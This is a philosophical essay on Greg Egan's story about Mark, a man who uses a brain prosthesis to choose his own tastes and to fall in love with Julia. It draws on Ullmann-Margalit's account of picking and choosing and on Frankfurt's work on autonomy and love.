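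The goal-preservation argument may explain why Mark is reluctant to turn the controls down. He now cares about Julia, and by his present preferences it would be a loss to become someone who didn't. But he would feel the same reluctance about any strong attachment he had given himself. If he had raised the controls for the next customer instead, he would now be protecting his feelings for her. So his reluctance can't show that he was right to adopt the new preference, only that he now has it.

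Egan takes this much further in *Diaspora*, a novel published later the same year. Most of its characters are software, and they can run "outlooks", packages of values and tastes often built from what he calls "ancestral reasons-to-be-cheerful". Ellis describes a character named Inoshiro, who tries to save the remaining biological humans from a burst of gamma rays and mostly fails. Inoshiro then adopts an outlook that teaches the futility of striving and makes it impossible to want to abandon the outlook. Inoshiro's preferences are now completely stable, but Ellis argues that being unable to change them makes Inoshiro less than a full person.

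Mark can still turn his controls down, but a better test of whether his feelings for Julia have captured him is whether they override the standards he had before he met her. Within minutes, he breaks his promise not to ask her out, while the controls are up, which looks like capture. But after they first sleep together, he tells her everything, including how he came to choose her. Saying nothing would have been safer if he only wanted to keep her. He is afraid of how she will react, and his rule against deceiving himself doesn't require him to be honest with her. When she ends the relationship, he doesn't pursue her.

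Mark's honesty and restraint are some evidence of stability, but the relationship is too short to test it very far. He had wondered whether, having chosen Julia, he could still come to disapprove of her because of something he learned about her, but she leaves before he finds out.

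## Whether chosen preferences are arbitrary, and whether they are one's own

Mark's history with Julia raises two doubts. He may have had no good reason to prefer her to anyone else, and his feelings for her may not have been real, since he produced them himself. Either doubt can be justified without the other. A waiter who forces himself to smile has a good reason to act cheerful, but he doesn't feel cheerful. If a woman falls in love with whoever sat next to her on a train, her love can be real and last forty years even though she had no particular reason to love that person.

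The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about taking options without reasons, and Harry Frankfurt about what makes a desire a person's own. Neither discusses Egan's story, but their distinctions fit it closely.

### Choosing and picking

In their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser reserved "choosing" for taking an option because one prefers it to the others. Taking an option when one's preferences are perfectly balanced is "picking". In a later essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take only one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. The guest has a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take one rather than another. Ullmann-Margalit adds that picking need not be trivial, because it requires only that the reasons balance.

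*Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) explains that options can be balanced in different ways. Cans of pickles on a supermarket shelf really are alike. Two doors may look alike although one hides a treasure. A traveller may book a hotel at random because comparing hotels would take more effort than it is worth. Picking is rational in all three cases.

Mark's diet is a choice, because his health gives him a reason to crave fruit instead of salt. His body is only partly a choice in this sense, because health rules out obesity, but other builds would presumably be just as healthy as the lean one he settles on. *The Concept of Picking* describes this common pattern, in which reasons narrow the options but leave more than one, so something other than reasons has to decide between them.

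Sexual orientation is harder to choose. To Mark, removing his attraction to either men or women feels as disfiguring as if he had lived with both for decades. He can't tell whether this reluctance is his own or "just the prosthesis defending itself". Tossing a coin would seem wrong here, as it wouldn't for choosing a sweet from a bowl. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) uses the term "hard cases" for situations in which there are reasons for each option, those reasons don't settle the choice, and picking arbitrarily still seems a mistake.

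Mark's response is to look for a fact that would decide it, in genetics and in his old scans. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a design for an AI that works in a similar way. Its goal is to carry out whatever values Nick Bostrom has written down and sealed in an envelope. It can't open the envelope, so it gives each possible set of values a probability and acts on the weighted average. Suppose Mark thought it 70 per cent likely that he would have grown up straight, and gave a relationship 10 points if it suited that orientation and 2 if it didn't. A relationship with a woman would be worth

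0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

and one with a man 4.4, so he would have his answer.

But this method assumes that Mark already had an orientation to discover. At twelve he had found some girls attractive without longing for any of them, and his orientation may not have been settled when the virus struck. Even if it was, he would be learning about a man he never became, and he would still have to decide whether to live as that man would have.

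Egan never shows him deciding whether to be gay or straight. When Julia later says she knows he is gay and doesn't mind, he tells her that he isn't, wonders whether to add "anymore", and says that he might have been. He may have made the choice in the bookshop, by turning up the controls for a woman.

Mark's choice of Julia comes closest to pure picking. He calls her a "randomly chosen stranger". He wants to love somebody, so he has a reason to turn up the controls for someone, just as the guest has a reason to take a sweet. But customers differ in ways that will matter to him later, and another might have stayed with him, so choosing Julia is more like choosing one of the two doors.

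Some days Mark thinks this must be how it is for everyone. People decide, partly by chance, to get to know somebody, and the rest follows. In a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser similarly suggest that picking may underlie "the very core of our being what we are".

### Whether reason can reach first values

Ullmann-Margalit separates causes, which operate physically, from reasons, which operate logically. Switches in the polymer cause Mark to enjoy fruit, and the risk of a heart attack is his reason for setting them that way. Letson writes that the "reasons" in the story are "entirely neurochemical-physiological", which is true of the causes of Mark's pleasure but not of his reasons for choosing it. The harder problem is whether such reasons eventually run out.

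Petersen sets out an argument, which he traces to Aristotle and David Hume, that we can't learn or defend our final goals by appeal to anything further. A chess program can learn to protect its queen because having one usually helps it win, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. It can't learn to value winning in this way. Learning means correcting errors, and an error is a departure from some standard. If the program corrected its goal of winning against a further standard, that standard would be its real final goal. Similarly, Mark eats fruit to stay healthy and wants health so that he can live longer. If asked what the longer life was for, he would eventually have to name something he valued for itself, and he couldn't defend that by pointing to anything further.

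Ullmann-Margalit came to the same conclusion by comparing people's most basic norms to the axioms of a deductive system, which are used to prove theorems but are not themselves proved within the system. On this view, people adopt these norms, in words Ben-Menahem quotes, "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons".

Ullmann-Margalit's second argument is about decisions that change the person who makes them. Someone who emigrates or marries may come to judge everything differently, and can't know beforehand what the new outlook will be like. Unlike the realistic agent in the chess example, which knows exactly what each change to itself will do, a human being has to decide from within what she calls "the prison of his present rationality base". According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2021), the philosopher L. A. Paul has since argued that there may be no satisfactory reasons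 for a choice such as whether to become a parent.

Broderick finds a similar view in Egan. In his 1999 mailing-list reply to Hal, the reader who found Egan's stories bleak, he wrote that people lack both an external meaning and any "reliable internal standpoint". In a review of *Luminous* included in that message, he discusses "Chaff", Egan's story about a drug that lets people rewrite their own minds, and asks who the self is that does the rewriting. Mark faces the same question whenever he moves a slider.

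Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions without reasons, but she denies that they have to. She thinks the comparison with axioms is misleading, because nobody's beliefs form an organised system, and people are often wrong about which of their commitments are basic. She prefers a comparison with scientific theories, which researchers test by their consequences. People who lose faith in communism, or in life on a kibbutz, usually start by disliking its results and only then question its foundations. Calling the results bad is a value judgement too, but they can make it from within the outlook they already have. Even axioms can come into doubt. Euclid's parallel postulate troubled mathematicians for centuries, and their attempts to settle its status led to new geometries.

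Mark can test his settings like this because the virus destroyed his capacity for pleasure but left pain, fear and shame intact. The shame he feels while raising the controls for Julia is some evidence against what he is doing. But he could ruin the test by turning pleasure up so far that it hid almost any bad result, just as it would hide a torn muscle. Petersen calls this fault "thinkful wishing", which is adjusting what one wants until it matches what one has, as people do when they decide that the grapes they couldn't reach were probably sour.

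Ben-Menahem's argument works well for people who have many values to compare with one another. A disillusioned communist usually has friendships and a sense of fairness that don't depend on the party. Mark starts with two rules and a few wishes, so he often has to pick a preference before he can try it, though he can then find out by trying it that it was a mistake.

For decisions that would transform a person, Ullmann-Margalit suggests replacing one large step with small ones that can be undone, as when a couple live together before marrying. The sliders suit this advice well, and De Vries tells Mark that he can always turn something up again if he changes his mind. With Julia, however, Mark can reverse only his own feelings.

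### Mark and Julia

At their first lunch, Julia tells Mark that she manages a dress shop a few blocks away. She shares the job and lives on half a salary because she hates being rushed. He tells her only that he has been unemployed since he was a student. Over the next lunches she talks about a trip to South America and a sister who is recovering from breast cancer. He almost mentions his tumour, but thinks it would sound like a plea for sympathy. In the evenings he watches the news so that he will have something to talk about besides himself. If she asked who his favourite singer or author was, he would not know what to answer.

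He wonders why he cares about her so much. The obvious answer is that he chose her, so he asks why he felt he had to choose anyone. He decides that most of the donors must have loved one person above all others, because evolution had favoured people who did. His feelings therefore have the same evolutionary origin as everyone else's. This comforts him, but he still doubts whether his feelings are real.

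He uses the controls during his first night with Julia. When he turns up a slider to feel a stronger glow of intimacy, she sees the effect in his eyes, touches his cheek and calls him a sweet man. He thinks of himself as a puppet and a robot, and tells her he has something to explain.

As he describes the cancer and the eighteen years after it, she looks horrified and then doubtful, because he sounds so matter-of-fact. He is frightened when he reaches the day they met, but he keeps going and sees tears in her eyes. He apologises for hurting her. She smiles and asks what he is sorry about. She says they chose each other, and adds, "It could have been different for both of us. But it wasn't."

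Mark walks home the next morning feeling weightless. At work he imagines telling his parents, who don't know about the prosthesis, that they did save his life. That evening Julia ends the relationship in a message saying that it is no one's fault, so she doesn't seem to be accusing him of tricking her.

Julia's first answer treated the two choices as alike, and they were alike in that either person could easily have met someone else. But Julia agreed to have coffee with a man whose manner she presumably liked, whereas Mark had fixed his feelings on her before they had spoken. She may have noticed this difference after a day's thought.

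### Whether control makes the feeling counterfeit

Shah (2020), in *Why Greg Egan Is Science Fiction's Next Superstar*, asks whether happiness is "even 'real'" when a person can choose what causes it. Mark's feelings are real in the plainest sense. Someone faking affection shows it without feeling it, but Mark does feel the intimacy that Julia sees in his eyes.

A better objection is that people want a partner's love to have something to do with who they are and to be hard to switch off. Mark's love began before he knew anything about Julia, and he could end it in seconds. She could fairly conclude that it showed nothing about her and gave her no security.

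Frankfurt's early work suggests a defence of chosen preferences. In a 1971 paper on free will, quoted in Pomona College course notes, he describes a man who has the will he wants but knows that this is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Frankfurt says that such a man feels his lack of freedom. By this standard, most people in love are less free than Mark, because they did not choose their feelings. Mark wanted to be able to love someone and made himself able to, so the control that troubles him would make the feeling more his own.

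This defence has a gap, since Mark wanted to love someone but had no wish to love Julia in particular. Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a being that doesn't care which of its desires moves it. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives the example of an addict who wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and has no preference about which desire wins. Mark is hardly a wanton, because he worries constantly about what he should want. But he had no more preference about whom to love than the addict has about which desire wins.

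*Betrayal of Love and Volitional Necessity* argues that desires about desires can't by themselves make a person's will definite, and that Frankfurt later introduced love, which limits what a person is able to will, partly to solve this problem. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, Frankfurt (2009) describes actions that are unforced and wholly voluntary, but to which we have no real alternative. For example, a father might be free to walk away from his child at a railway station but unable to bring himself to do it. Frankfurt holds that without such limits, our decisions would be arbitrary and our wills too empty to be autonomous. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* reports this view but argues against it, holding that people can form commitments of their own without such necessities.

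If Frankfurt is right, whether Mark's love is genuine depends on whether he could bring himself to delete it, not on whether he has the ability. While he is with Julia, he suspects that he couldn't, and even on the night she leaves he doesn't try. That answers the charge that his love wasn't his own, but Julia could still want more security than his unwillingness to delete it provides.

### The argument from inheritance

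Mark gives his own answer in the last scene. Watching his father, he reflects that he carries him in his head, along with his mother and ten million ancestors, and asks, "What difference did 4,000 more make?" He thinks everyone has to make a life out of a legacy that is partly universal and partly particular, shaped by natural selection and by chance, and that he has only had to face the details "a little more starkly".

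Twelve generations back, a person has up to 2¹² = 4,096 ancestors, about as many as Mark has donors. This helps his case, since almost any other man Julia met would also have about that many. But each parent passes on only half of his or her genes, so each of those ancestors contributes one part in 4,096 on average, and the child receives a single combination. Mark, by contrast, received every donor's tastes at full strength and had to narrow them down himself.

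His argument therefore works against anyone who thinks his feelings can't be his because they came from other people, but it doesn't apply to the complaint about control. His father never set his own feelings and can't revise them in an evening. Mark could reply that everybody has some control, since people can avoid someone they want to stop loving or teach themselves to like olives. The difference is then one of degree, but the degree matters to a partner. An ordinary man who wanted to stop loving Julia would find it slow and difficult, and she could take some comfort from that.

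This difference might not last. On the night of his confession, Mark expects the prosthesis to adapt enough within a few weeks that he can leave the controls alone. After the break-up, he imagines asking De Vries to remove the software, which would leave him with no more power over his feelings than anyone else has. He thinks this wouldn't help, because he would "never be able to forget where everything I felt had come from". Julia, who had known for only a day, seems to have had the same difficulty.
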